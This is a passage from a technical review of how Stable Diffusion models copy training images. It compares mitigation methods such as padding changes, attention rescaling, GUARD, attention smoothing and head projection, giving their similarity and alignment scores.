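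Kim and No's conclusion that the word vectors have minimal influence on memorisation is too strong. They interpret scores near 0.5 as minimal visual change, but when selecting their prompts they required a score of at least 0.5 against the training image. By that standard, the average picture, at 0.42, is no longer a clear match. The results do support the weaker claim that the padding matters more than the words for these prompts. The padding also fills far more positions, roughly 60 in a typical MemBench prompt compared with about 15 for the words.

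They say that masking all the padding makes the image collapse. The average CLIP score does not reflect this, since it is 0.29 whether they mask the padding or the words, and 0.32 when they mask only the end token. Masking the padding and masking the words differ much more in how far they move the image from the copy than in how well the image matches the prompt.

A vector set to zero produces a zero key and a zero value, so its position still takes a share of the attention but contributes nothing to the picture. Dozens of such positions are an unusual input for the model, which may explain some of the damage. Another experiment avoids this by swapping vectors between two prompts. Swapping only the end vectors had no visible effect, but swapping the end and padding vectors together changed the picture to match the other prompt. Kim and No show a single example of this and give no scores.

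### Why masking one duplicate changes nothing

Suppose that $k$ positions contain the same summary, with the same attention score $s$ and the same value vector $v$. Their combined contribution to an image location is

$$\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s} + R}\;v,$$

where $R$ is the sum of the softmax terms for all the other positions. Reducing $k$ from 67 to 66 barely changes this fraction, whereas reducing it to 1 nearly eliminates it.

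In an invented example using the nine-token prompt above, the beginning token has a score of 6 and every other position has a score of 1. The 67 summary vectors together receive 29.9% of the attention. Masking the end token lowers their share to 29.5%, and masking the 66 padding vectors lowers it to 0.6%.

Real scores are less even than this. Chen and colleagues located copied regions using the "bright ending", which is late attention to the end token. Kim and No found that it extends to several of the padding tokens that follow, so masking only the end token leaves those padding tokens in place.

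The end and padding vectors can also duplicate information held in the word vectors. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues found this in experiments on ordinary prompts. Given the prompt "a man without glasses", Stable Diffusion tends to draw the glasses anyway. The glasses stayed when the researchers zeroed either the vector for "glasses" or all the end and padding vectors, and disappeared only when they zeroed both.

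A model may need less of the summary to draw a concept than to copy a training image. *TRCE* (2025), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from image models, cancelled the attention to the repeated end tokens in a prompt for a photo of a person without clothes. The person appeared clothed when attention to all of these tokens was cancelled, but the nudity returned when one or two were left. In Kim and No's experiment, leaving one summary vector did not bring back the copy. The prompts and procedures differ, but the two results suggest that weakening the padding can prevent the model from copying a particular photograph while preserving much of the prompt's meaning.

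### How trigger tokens fit in

Wen and colleagues greatly reduced copying by changing just two words of the prompt before encoding it. This need not conflict with the finding that word vectors matter less than padding, because Kim and No changed the vectors after encoding.

In "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", replacing "Ann" before encoding can change 71 of the 77 vectors: the four for the name and all 67 summary vectors. Masking the vector for "Ann" after encoding changes only that vector, and leaves the influence that the encoder has already spread to later positions. A word can therefore be a trigger token even if its own vector contributes little.

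This does not fully explain Wen and colleagues' ranking, because they calculated their gradients after encoding and some word positions still scored highest. But a position can score high even if the model would still copy the image without it. Duplication can also make the summary look less important than it is. If 67 identical vectors share its influence equally, each has only one sixty-seventh of the combined gradient, so a ranking of single positions can place them all below a word.

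Kim and No kept only prompts that reproduce a single training image, which excludes typical template cases. Ren and colleagues' attention measurements point to a larger role for the words in template copies, so the padding may matter less in those copies than results on the 458 prompts suggest.

### Consequences for the three families

Inserting a random word or number changes every summary vector, but the new summary still describes nearly the same sentence, and the padding repeats it dozens of times. In the example, four extra tokens replace only four of the 66 padding positions. Whether the model still copies the image depends on how far the insertion moves the summary, which a random choice does not control.

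Embedding optimisation adjusts all the positions together, so it can shift all the near-copies the same way. Random noise is less effective against duplicates because it moves each one differently, and attention then averages them. If 67 copies have equal weights, averaging reduces independent noise of size 0.1 to about $0.1/\sqrt{67} \approx 0.012$. This argument applies to version 1.4, so it cannot explain why Gaussian noise did so little in Somepalli and colleagues' tests, which used version 2.1.

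An attention-rescaling method therefore has to weaken the summary tokens as a group, as Ren and colleagues' mask does. Reducing attention to only the most prominent token achieves little if that token is the end token and its near-copies keep their attention weight.

### Two ways to change the padding

Kim and No propose two remedies that need no retraining, gradients or detector. The first replaces the padding token with "!" before encoding and then masks the end token's vector. The "!" tokens come after the prompt, so their vectors can still contain some information from it, but they are no longer near-copies of the vector that CLIP optimised.

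The second keeps the usual padding and masks 70% of the padding vectors, starting next to the end token. For the nine-token prompt, that is about 46 of the 66 vectors. In the invented example, the summary's share of attention falls from 29.9% to 10.7%.

The table gives the results for the 458 memorised prompts and for 1,500 ordinary prompts, 500 each from COCO, Lexica and LAION. The aesthetic score is a model's estimate of visual appeal, and higher is better.

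| Change | SSCD score, memorised | CLIP score, memorised | CLIP score, ordinary | Aesthetic score, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | 0.35 | 5.47 |
| "!" as padding | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 5.49 |
| "!" as padding, end token masked | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 5.42 |
| 70% of padding masked | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 5.41 |

Changing the padding token accounts for most of the drop in the score. Masking the end token as well lowers the score from 0.14 to 0.08, although it had almost no effect with the original padding. The duplication account predicts this, because with "!" as padding the end vector no longer has near-copies to replace it.

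The remedies also make the images more varied. Kim and No compared images from different random seeds using LPIPS, a score that is higher when two images look less alike. The score rose from 0.04 without mitigation to between 0.64 and 0.67 with the remedies.

They regard the small losses on ordinary prompts as within the noise. However, the spread they report measures variation between individual images, and the average over 1,500 prompts is much more precise. A drop of 0.01 in the CLIP score may therefore be real, but it is small enough that an operator could reasonably apply either remedy to every prompt.

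The first remedy also casts doubt on Kim and No's conclusion that words alone cannot guide the model. They based it on a test in which they kept only the word vectors and set the rest to zero, which severely degraded the pictures. But with "!" as padding and the end token masked, the pictures match the prompt well. Either the "!" vectors supply some of the meaning, or the zeros caused some of the earlier damage.

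The pictures changed less on less strictly selected prompts. Kim and No report that the first remedy scored 0.16 on MemBench's 3,000 prompts and 0.39 on Webster's 500. The higher score may partly reflect surviving template copies. But Webster's set also contains prompts without a confirmed copy, and two images with the same starting noise can share a layout even when neither is a copy. Comparing the images with the unmodified output can't distinguish between these explanations.

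### Why Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies less

Kim and No also claim that version 2.1 produces so few exact copies mainly because of the change of padding, rather than the removal of duplicate images. But Stability AI changed both between the versions and also replaced the text encoder with OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP. Comparing the two finished models cannot separate the effects of these changes.

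The kinds of copies that remain do not settle the question either. Most are template copies, which fits Webster's explanation that the filter missed images with one varying region. Hong and colleagues also suspect repeated layouts, and often found more than 100 images on the web that shared a layout but had different colours. The padding explanation fits too if template copies depend more on the words than on the padding.

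Template copying also occurs in DeepFloyd IF, so it does not require repeated CLIP end tokens. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* notes that this model uses a different text encoder, T5. When Webster ran prompts selected for Stable Diffusion 1 on it, the model produced 15 template copies and two exact copies. Its developers had also removed duplicates from the training data, so the small number of exact copies again has more than one possible cause.

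*Padding Tone* (2025) provides evidence that the choice of padding token matters. It tested several models on 500 ordinary prompts, replacing each prompt's padding vectors with vectors from an input made only of padding, which contain nothing about the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2, this hardly changed the CLIP score. The end token alone gave 0.31, against 0.33 for the full embedding. Kim and No say their results contradict this work, but *Padding Tone* did not test version 1.4. The findings are compatible if padding carries the sentence's meaning when it repeats the end token but carries little when it consists of "!".

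Kim and No's first remedy isolates the effect of the padding, because it changes only the padding token, not the model or its training data. However, it tests only how version 1.4 retrieves copies it has already learned. That model learned them with end-token padding, so new padding replaces most of the input it associates with each image. A model trained with "!" padding from the start could learn to associate the image with the "!" vectors instead.

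Neutral padding does not prevent memorisation. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned version 2.1, which already used "!" as padding, and found that copying rose when they repeated images with identical captions.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, comes closest to testing de-duplication on its own. It compares two small models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. One was trained on data with only exact duplicates removed, and the other on data with near-duplicates, identified with SSCD, removed as well. The researchers generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images. They counted an output as potentially memorised if it belonged to a group of at least ten that all closely resembled one another. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of such outputs by a factor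 of five.

The paper mentions no difference in padding between the two models, so the data is the most likely cause of the reduction. However, the researchers did not check the outputs against the training images, and small models may behave differently from the full one. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) found a weaker effect in an earlier experiment. Retraining a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, after removing duplicates reduced memorisation only modestly. The 2023 paper predicted a larger effect for models such as Stable Diffusion, where duplication and copying were more strongly related.

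Experiments therefore directly support de-duplication as a cause of the decline, but no training experiment yet directly supports the padding explanation. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to train the same model with each kind of padding, on data with and without duplicates. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

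## Changing attention for chosen tokens, heads and steps

Uniform rescaling reduces every word's share of attention by the same proportion, even for words the picture needs. Three methods from 2026 are more selective. GUARD weakens only the tokens that receive unusually high attention. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* spreads attention across neighbouring tokens in the early steps, doubles the weight of the prompt's words and almost removes the padding. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* treats all tokens alike and weakens particular heads.

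### GUARD: finding the tokens with unusually high attention

Zhao and colleagues introduced GUARD (Guidance Using Attractive-Repulsive Dynamics) in *You Don't Need All That Attention*. They found that the tokens attracting the extra attention vary. When version 1.4 produces an exact copy, the end token stands out, but several other tokens often stand out more. GUARD therefore searches each prompt for the relevant tokens at every sampling step.

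For each token position $i$, it takes the highest attention weight that the token receives at any image location $q$, then compares this maximum with those of the other positions:

$$M_i = \max_q A_{q,i}, \qquad Z_i = \frac{M_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the maxima. A position counts as a spike if $Z_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Because the formula uses the maximum, a token can count even if it affects only one part of the picture.

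Zhao and colleagues give $\tau = 3$ as an example, which would select only extreme outliers, but most of the values they tried were lower. The table shows the ranges they searched for each type of copy, along with two other settings explained below.

| Type of copy | Threshold $\tau$ | Attenuation factor $\alpha$ | Repulsion $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, version 1.4 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.1–2 |
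| Template, version 1.4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.1–2 |
| Template, version 2.0 | 1.5–3 | 0.5–0.9 | 2–6 |

For verbatim copies, a token counts as a spike even if its attention is only slightly above average. The duplicated padding may explain why such low thresholds work. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction $1/(1+\tau^2)$ can lie $\tau$ or more standard deviations above the mean. With $\tau = 3$, this is 10%, or seven of the 77 positions. A nine-token prompt on version 1.4 has 67 nearly identical summary tokens, so a threshold of 3 could never select them all. With $\tau = 0.3$, the limit rises to 70 positions. If GUARD does select most of the padding in these cases, it changes attention at more positions than the term "spikes" suggests.

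The published formula also applies to the beginning token, which receives most of the attention. An implementation presumably has to exempt this token, since lowering its score would increase the attention on the words.

High attention on one token can also occur without copying. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another. With "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably draws the castle but rarely the coaster. In 253 of 300 such prompts, the token for the dominant concept received the most attention at the first step in the low-resolution layers they examined. GUARD could flag such a token and weaken a landmark the user asked for, even when the model is not copying a training image.

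### GUARD: steering away from the copy

GUARD multiplies the attention score of each flagged token by a factor $\alpha < 1$ before the softmax. In the earlier six-token example, the trigger word had a score of 3 and 21.2% of the attention. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its score falls to 1.5 and its share to 5.7%, while the share of each ordinary word rises from 2.9% to 3.4%. Like uniform rescaling, GUARD has the weakness that multiplying a negative score by $\alpha$ raises it.

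The U-Net now makes three noise predictions at each step instead of two. One uses the empty prompt, one uses the prompt with normal attention ($\epsilon^-$), and one uses the prompt with the spikes weakened ($\epsilon^+$). GUARD combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + s\,(\epsilon^+ - \epsilon_\emptyset) - r\,(\epsilon^- - \epsilon_\emptyset).$$

The term with $s$ attracts the image towards the weakened version, and the term with $r$ repels it from what the model would normally have drawn. Rearranging the formula separates two effects:

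$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\emptyset + (s-r)(\epsilon^- - \epsilon_\emptyset) + s\,(\epsilon^+ - \epsilon^-).$$

The middle term is ordinary guidance with the scale reduced from $s$ to $s-r$. The last term adds $s$ times the change caused by weakening the spikes. If $r = s-1$, the formula matches full re-anchoring in PRSS, except that the weakened prediction replaces the paraphrase.

If GUARD finds no spikes, $\epsilon^+$ and $\epsilon^-$ are identical, and its only effect is to reduce the guidance. With $s = 7.5$ and the values of $r$ tried for version 2.0, the guidance scale would fall to between 1.5 and 5.5, so an ordinary picture would follow its prompt less closely. Zhao and colleagues found no significant loss of quality on 200 ordinary prompts, but they tested attenuation alone, with $r = 0$. Their result therefore supports applying attenuation, but not the full method, to every prompt.

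Repulsion adds fairly little to attenuation. With settings chosen for the lowest SSCD score, repulsion reduced the score from 0.109 to 0.079 for verbatim copies on version 1.4, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.282 to 0.266. For template copies, the SSCD score went from 0.530 to 0.517 on version 1.4, which is within the margin of error, and stayed at 0.193 on version 2.0. The clearest benefit was on version 2.0, where FID improved from 245.9 to 212.7. Although GUARD processes the three predictions as one batch, it took 11.0 seconds per image on version 1.4, compared with 7.8 for attenuation alone.

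Zhao and colleagues also varied where and when they applied the method:

- **Target.** They tried a paraphrase of the prompt as the target for attraction. The weakened version of the original prompt worked better for all three types of copy.
- **Blocks.** The U-Net shrinks its internal representation in downsampling blocks, processes it in a middle block and enlarges it again in upsampling blocks. For a memorised prompt on version 1.4, attention to the end token was highest in the middle block, followed by the downsampling blocks, and it stayed high throughout. For a paraphrase and an unrelated prompt it soon faded. GUARD therefore acts only on the middle and downsampling blocks, which gave a better balance between copying and quality than acting on all of them.
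- **Heads.** When they weakened spikes only in the heads that focused most on the trigger, the SSCD score for verbatim copies did not go below about 0.3. With all heads it reached about 0.1. For template copies on version 2.0 the choice made little difference.
- **Steps.** Acting at full strength in all 50 steps generally gave a better balance between SSCD and CLIP scores than stopping halfway or fading the effect out.

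### Spreading attention before strengthening it

Most mitigation methods weaken the influence of the text. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo and colleagues argue that the model needs more information from the words in order to draw a different picture that still fits the prompt. Their method leaves the empty-prompt prediction unchanged. In the other prediction, it changes the attention weights after the softmax:

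1. In the early steps, smooth the weights across token positions. Each token's new weight is an average of its own weight and those of its neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. A Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$ sets how quickly their influence falls. The beginning token keeps its weight.
2. At every step, multiply the weights of the prompt's words by 2 and those of the padding by 0.1. The beginning and end tokens keep their weights.

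Smoothing lasts for the first 5 of 50 steps on version 1.4 and the first 10 on version 2.0. The smoothed weights no longer have to sum to 1. Because weights are always positive, multiplying them avoids the problem that GUARD and uniform rescaling have with negative scores.

Doubling the weight of the words might be expected to strengthen a trigger too. A calculation for one token shows why it need not do so while smoothing is active. Suppose that a word in the middle of a long prompt has 20% of the attention, and ignore the attention on its neighbours. With $\sigma = 1$, the weights change as follows:

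| Distance from the word | Before | After smoothing | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| 1 position, each side | 0 | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| 2 positions, each side | 0 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 positions, each side | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The total doubles to 40%, but the word's own position gets only 16%, about 0.8 of its original weight. With $\sigma = 4$, it gets 0.2 of its original weight. If the copy depends on that one vector, the vector's influence falls, but its meaning can still become stronger overall if the neighbouring vectors carry part of it.

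Joo and colleagues prove this under an assumption about how similar the neighbouring value vectors are. Let $\kappa$ be the share of weight that returns to the original position after smoothing, and let $\varepsilon$ limit how much of a shared feature the smoothing can lose. Multiplying the words' weights by $\lambda_w$ preserves the feature and still weakens the original position if

$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} \le \lambda_w < \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

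With $\sigma = 1$, $\kappa$ is 0.399 and the upper limit on the factor is about 2.5, so a factor of 2 works if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5. This condition holds if the feature changes by no more than 69% of its strength from one position to the next. With $\sigma = 4$, the feature may change by only 16%, because the smoothing reaches much further.

At $\sigma = 4$ it reaches 12 positions in each direction, beyond the ends of most memorised prompts. Some of the weight then falls on the padding, where the method multiplies it by 0.1 instead of 2. A second proof covers such cases. In its example, a word in a four-token prompt starts with about 90% of the attention and ends with 38% of that weight, while the total weight over all positions rises by 42%.

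Neither proof covers the later steps. On version 1.4, the method doubles the weight of every word, including any trigger, for 45 steps without spreading it. It must therefore rely on the early steps to move the picture away from the copy, and on the weakened padding.

### What smoothing contributes

Joo and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 340 of Webster's prompts for version 1.4, generating eight images per prompt. They class 264 of these prompts as template and 76 as verbatim.

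| Change to the attention weights | SSCD score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5465 | 0.3028 | 0.06 |
| Reweighting only | 0.2052 | 0.2604 | −0.37 |
| Smoothing with σ = 4, then reweighting | 0.2088 | 0.2687 | −0.26 |
| Smoothing with σ = 1, then reweighting | 0.2200 | 0.2737 | −0.20 |
| Reweighting only, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.3831 | 0.2913 | 0.05 |
| Smoothing with σ = 4, then reweighting, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.3312 | 0.2793 | −0.02 |

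Reweighting alone reduced copying slightly more than the complete method. Smoothing with $\sigma = 4$ recovered about a fifth of the CLIP score lost to reweighting, but raised similarity very slightly. The one-token calculation therefore shows how stronger text can accompany less copying, but not where most of the reduction came from. Smoothing reduced copying on average only when the weights were rescaled to sum to 1, and it then lowered the CLIP score.

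The padding is the more likely source. In separate tests, reducing the padding's weight lowered both the SSCD and CLIP scores. Raising the words' factor from 1 to 2 increased the CLIP score. The SSCD score was about the same at both factors but higher in between. With "Blue Guitar - Throw Pillow", for example, the pillow was blue and the guitar brown at a factor of 1, and both were blue at a factor of 2. These results fit the evidence that copies on version 1.4 depend heavily on the padding.

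The Gaussian curve itself seems to matter little. Joo and colleagues also tried spreading 1% of the attention equally over all 77 positions before reweighting. This gave an SSCD score of 0.185 and a CLIP score of 0.258, almost the same as Gaussian smoothing with $\sigma = 10$. Favouring neighbouring tokens over distant ones therefore had no clear advantage in these tests.

### Keeping or masking the end token

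Joo and colleagues keep the end token at full weight because it carries context from the whole prompt, whereas Kim and No mask it after replacing the padding with "!". These choices differ, but the results supporting them are more similar.

With $\sigma = 4$, also reducing the end token's weight to 0.1 lowered the SSCD score from 0.208 to 0.190, the CLIP score from 0.262 to 0.257 and ImageReward from −0.41 to −0.57. In Kim and No's test, masking the end token after changing the padding lowered the SSCD and CLIP scores slightly, and the aesthetic score on memorised prompts fell from 5.21 to 5.09. In both cases, the end token still contributed a little to copying once its near-copies in the padding were weak or gone, but it also contributed to picture quality.

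Whether keeping the end token is better depends on the measure of quality. Weakening it and using narrower smoothing, with $\sigma = 1$, gives almost the same SSCD score (0.211) as keeping it with $\sigma = 4$. The ImageReward is lower (−0.51 against −0.41), but the CLIP score is slightly higher (0.265 against 0.262).

Neither approach needs to reduce attention on the prompt's words. Kim and No found that their remedy substantially reduced attention on the end token and the padding but hardly changed attention on the last five words of the prompt.

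### Size and direction of the guidance

Embedding optimisation treats a large text-conditional noise prediction as the thing to reduce. Joo and colleagues tested whether a smaller size is enough to prevent copying. At each step they computed this prediction from the same latent with normal attention, $g_0$, and with changed attention, $g_F$. They then combined the size of one with the direction of the other:

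$$\lVert g_F \rVert \frac{g_0}{\lVert g_0 \rVert} \quad\text{(new size only)}, \qquad \lVert g_0 \rVert \frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F \rVert} \quad\text{(new direction only)}.$$

| Direction | Size | SSCD score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.5465 | 0.3028 |
| Normal | Changed | 0.4988 | 0.2964 |
| Changed | Normal | 0.3433 | 0.2826 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.3458 | 0.2851 |

Changing only the size lowered the SSCD score by 0.048, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.036 to 0.061. Changing only the direction lowered it by 0.203, as much as changing both did.

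Kim and colleagues' account of guidance may explain this. A smaller text-conditional prediction acts like a smaller guidance scale, so early in sampling the estimate of the finished latent still moves towards the training image, but not as far. Changing the direction of movement can lead to a different picture.

This is strong evidence that size alone does not explain copying, but size may still play a part. The test reduced the size only as much as this change in attention did, and a larger reduction might have done more. The GUARD experiments give some indication of the limits of reducing it. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the guidance scale to 1 without any other mitigation, the average SSCD score was still 0.571.

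The test also used a variant of the method that smoothed attention only among the prompt's words, with a width of 1, and rescaled the weights to sum to 1. The main method doesn't rescale the weights, so it may change the size of the guidance more. It reduced the SSCD score much further, to 0.209, but the test can't show how much of that additional reduction comes from the change in guidance size.

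Size can still help detect memorised prompts, even if it is not the main cause of copying. Embedding optimisation reduces copying, but this does not show that a smaller size prevents it, because a new embedding can also change the direction.

### Weakening particular attention heads

In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian and colleagues look for the heads whose attention depends most on the prompt. For each head, they compare the attention map for the prompt, $A^c$, with the map for the empty prompt, $A^u$:

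$$S = 1 - \frac{\langle A^c, A^u \rangle}{\lVert A^c \rVert\,\lVert A^u \rVert}.$$

The score is 0 if the two maps are the same and approaches 1 as they have less in common. Since most of the weight in both maps is normally on the beginning token, a high score probably means the prompt has drawn attention away from it.

At the first step on version 1.4, memorised prompts had more heads with unusually high scores than ordinary prompts did, mainly in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers. In deeper layers the two groups looked similar. A score counts as unusually high if it exceeds the third quartile of the head's layer by 0.15 times the interquartile range. Version 1.4 has eight heads per layer, and with the definition of the quartile used, at most two of them can be above it. The difference between memorised and ordinary prompts is still meaningful, but the small number of heads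 is partly a result of the definition and is not evidence in itself.

An ablation by Lian and colleagues provides better evidence. They weakened three heads in each of the first four layers. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, as expected, because a random choice of three from eight includes at least one of the top three 82% of the time.

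### Removing part of a head's output

At the first step, the mitigation method selects the $k$ highest-scoring heads in each of the first four layers. It uses the same heads for all later steps, because heads that score high tend to keep doing so. The default is $k = 3$ for version 1.4, or 12 of 128 heads, and $k = 4$ for version 2.0. The first two layers of version 2.0 have only five heads each, so the method changes most of the heads there.

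For each selected head, let $H^c$ be its output with the prompt and $H^u$ its output with the empty prompt. The difference $R = H^c - H^u$ is the prompt's effect on that head. The method subtracts the part of $H^c$ that points in this direction:

$$\tilde H^c = H^c - \lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c, R \rangle}{\lVert R \rVert^2}\,R.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, it removes that part completely, but not necessarily the prompt's whole effect. If $H^c$ and $H^u$ are equally large, the result lies halfway between them, so half of the effect remains. If the prompt makes the output much larger, the method removes nearly all of the effect.

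This may be why projection preserves more of the prompt than setting the selected heads' outputs to zero. On version 1.4, both methods gave an SSCD score of 0.158, but the CLIP score was 0.259 with projection and 0.248 with zeroing.

The number of heads made little difference across the range in the table. Each cell gives the SSCD score followed by the CLIP score on version 1.4. Without mitigation, these scores were 0.512 and 0.301.

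| $\lambda$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.169 / 0.261 | 0.158 / 0.259 | 0.153 / 0.258 |
| 0.85 | 0.175 / 0.261 | 0.160 / 0.261 | 0.157 / 0.259 |
| 0.70 | 0.182 / 0.263 | 0.170 / 0.264 | 0.168 / 0.264 |

Doubling the number of heads from two to four per layer lowered the SSCD score by only about 0.015, so two heads per layer already account for most of the reduction. The choice of layers mattered far more:

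| Layers changed | SSCD, version 1.4 | CLIP | SSCD, version 2.0 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| 1–4 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 5–8 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 9–12 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
| 13–16 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |
| 5–16 | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.235 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 | 0.146 | 0.221 |

Changing the first four layers had the largest effect on both versions, but later layers also contribute to copying. On version 2.0, changing layers 5–8 lowered the SSCD score by more than a third. On version 1.4, changing the last four layers lowered the SSCD score by 0.116 and the CLIP score by only 0.004, a smaller CLIP loss per point of similarity removed than with the first four.

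The method always selects $k$ heads, even for an ordinary prompt, but this seems to do little harm. On 500 COCO captions with version 1.4, the CLIP score was 0.339 both with and without the method. The score fell more on memorised prompts, perhaps partly because the training image, which often matched its caption well, no longer appeared.

### Whether a few heads are enough

*Finding NeMo* offers partial support, because it located individual neurons linked to copying in the value projections of cross-attention. Lian and colleagues found that their selected heads contained 77% of these neurons in the first four layers, compared with about 38% expected from choosing three of eight heads at random. Jeong and Lee also describe memorisation as localised in specific heads, unlike the dominance of one concept over another, which their ablations found to be spread across many heads.

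GUARD's results for verbatim copies suggest the opposite, since limiting it to selected heads left much more copying. But the two methods change the selected heads differently. GUARD chooses heads that focus sharply on a trigger and lowers only the flagged tokens' scores, so other tokens with similar information can take their place. Projection changes the head's whole output, whichever tokens it came from. With $k = 3$, projection lowered the SSCD score for verbatim copies on version 1.4 from 0.79 to 0.20.

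*Finding DoRI* (2025) raises a more basic objection, as its results suggest that a memorised image has no fixed location in the network. Its experiments adjusted different adversarial embeddings until each made the model reproduce the same training image. These embeddings produced very different activations in every type of U-Net layer tested. Projection does not need a fixed location, because it selects heads again for each prompt, but the heads that matter for a caption may differ from those that matter for another input that produces the same image.

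## How much copying each method removes, and what it costs

All the methods described so far reduced copying in their developers' own tests, but those tests used different prompts, settings and reference images. Five papers from 2026 test several methods side by side, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

### One setting per method

Kim and No compared five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their 458 memorised prompts and ten random seeds per prompt.

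| Method | SSCD score | Spread across seeds | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token addition | 0.58 | ±0.32 | 0.31 |
| Random number addition | 0.53 | ±0.28 | 0.31 |
| Embedding optimisation, target 3 | 0.51 | ±0.35 | 0.32 |
| Uniform attention rescaling, C = 1.25 | 0.09 | ±0.06 | 0.30 |
| "!" as padding, end token masked | 0.08 | ±0.06 | 0.31 |

The last two methods removed almost all copying, but their CLIP scores were 0.01 or 0.02 lower than with embedding optimisation. However, Kim and No tested only prompts that consistently produced copies, which excludes most template copies. They also compared each picture with the unmitigated one, not with the training image, so these scores aren't comparable with those in other papers.

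The spread is the standard deviation of one prompt's scores across seeds, averaged over prompts. A mean of 0.51 with a spread of 0.35 means that some seeds produce much more copying than others. For example, half the seeds could score 0.86 and the other half 0.16. A user who generated four pictures would then get at least one copy 94% of the time. With rescaling or new padding, the scores stay low for nearly every seed.

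The target loss may explain much of the poor result for embedding optimisation. Majhi and Bagchi audited the method one image at a time and measured a median loss of 2.5 for memorised prompts. If Kim and No also optimised single images, a target of 3 would have left many of their prompts unchanged, and an unchanged image scores 1.

In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, embedding optimisation with the same target of 3 gave an SSCD score of 0.13 on Webster's 500 prompts, the lowest in Joo and colleagues' main comparison on version 1.4. Kim and No reported 0.65 for the same prompts and target. Batch size may explain part of the gap. Joo and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, and if they optimised all ten together, a target of 3 corresponds to about 0.95 per image, which is much stricter. The two papers also use different reference images, which could also contribute.

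Results on MemBench's 3,000 prompts were similar to those on the 458. Kim and No measured SSCD scores of 0.79 for embedding optimisation, 0.15 for uniform rescaling and 0.16 for the new padding. The CLIP scores were 0.31, 0.29 and 0.30 respectively. They again used one setting per method.

### Trade-off curves

Most methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the number of random tokens, the target loss or the factor $C$. A trade-off curve plots the results at several settings, usually with the CLIP score on the horizontal axis and the SSCD score on the vertical axis. The best results lie at the lower right, where the CLIP score is high and the SSCD score is low. A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other tested setting improves one score without worsening the other.

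Comparing methods at a single setting can mislead, as it does for two of Joo and colleagues' methods. Embedding optimisation with a target of 3 gave an SSCD similarity score of 0.133, about half the 0.278 from uniform rescaling with $C = 1.25$, but a target of 6 gave a higher score of 0.312. The two methods' curves of SSCD against CLIP score nearly touch. The target of 6 gave a CLIP score of 0.273, while rescaling with $C = 1.15$ gave an SSCD score of 0.309 and the same CLIP score.

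Asthana and Belagiannis plotted copying against prompt alignment and visual appeal, partly using MemBench's prompts. For every method, less copying came with lower alignment and appeal. At the same CLIP score, their loss, which adds direction to the original measure, left less similarity to training images than both uniform rescaling and the original embedding optimisation.

### Changing the guidance or the starting noise

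Two other methods appear on many of these curves, and both leave the prompt, its embedding and the attention alone. Jain and colleagues proposed the first in 2025. They argue that copying happens when the sampler applies guidance inside an "attraction basin", a region of noisy latents from which guidance leads to the training image. As *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* describes the method, it switches guidance off until the latent has left this region:

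$$\tilde\epsilon = \begin{cases} \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) & \text{before the transition,} \\ \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\Delta_t & \text{after it,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the text-conditional noise prediction. The sampler tracks the size of $\Delta_t$ and places the transition at its first local minimum or just after a sharp drop. A stronger version reverses the guidance before the transition, using $\epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) - w\,\Delta_t$ to push the latent out sooner.

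With delayed guidance, the prompt doesn't affect the early steps, which set the layout. Reversed guidance steers the image away from the prompt, which probably explains its low CLIP scores in the comparisons below.

Han and colleagues (also 2025) instead adjust the starting noise so that the text has less effect at the first step and the latent leaves the basin earlier under normal guidance. One version optimises the noise for each image until the text-conditional noise prediction reaches a target size, and another adjusts a whole batch together. The sharpness measure mentioned earlier is also used to optimise the starting noise, to avoid sharp peaks in probability. In Lian and colleagues' example pictures, both ways of changing the noise often caused blur, artefacts or a loss of fine texture.

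### Results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0

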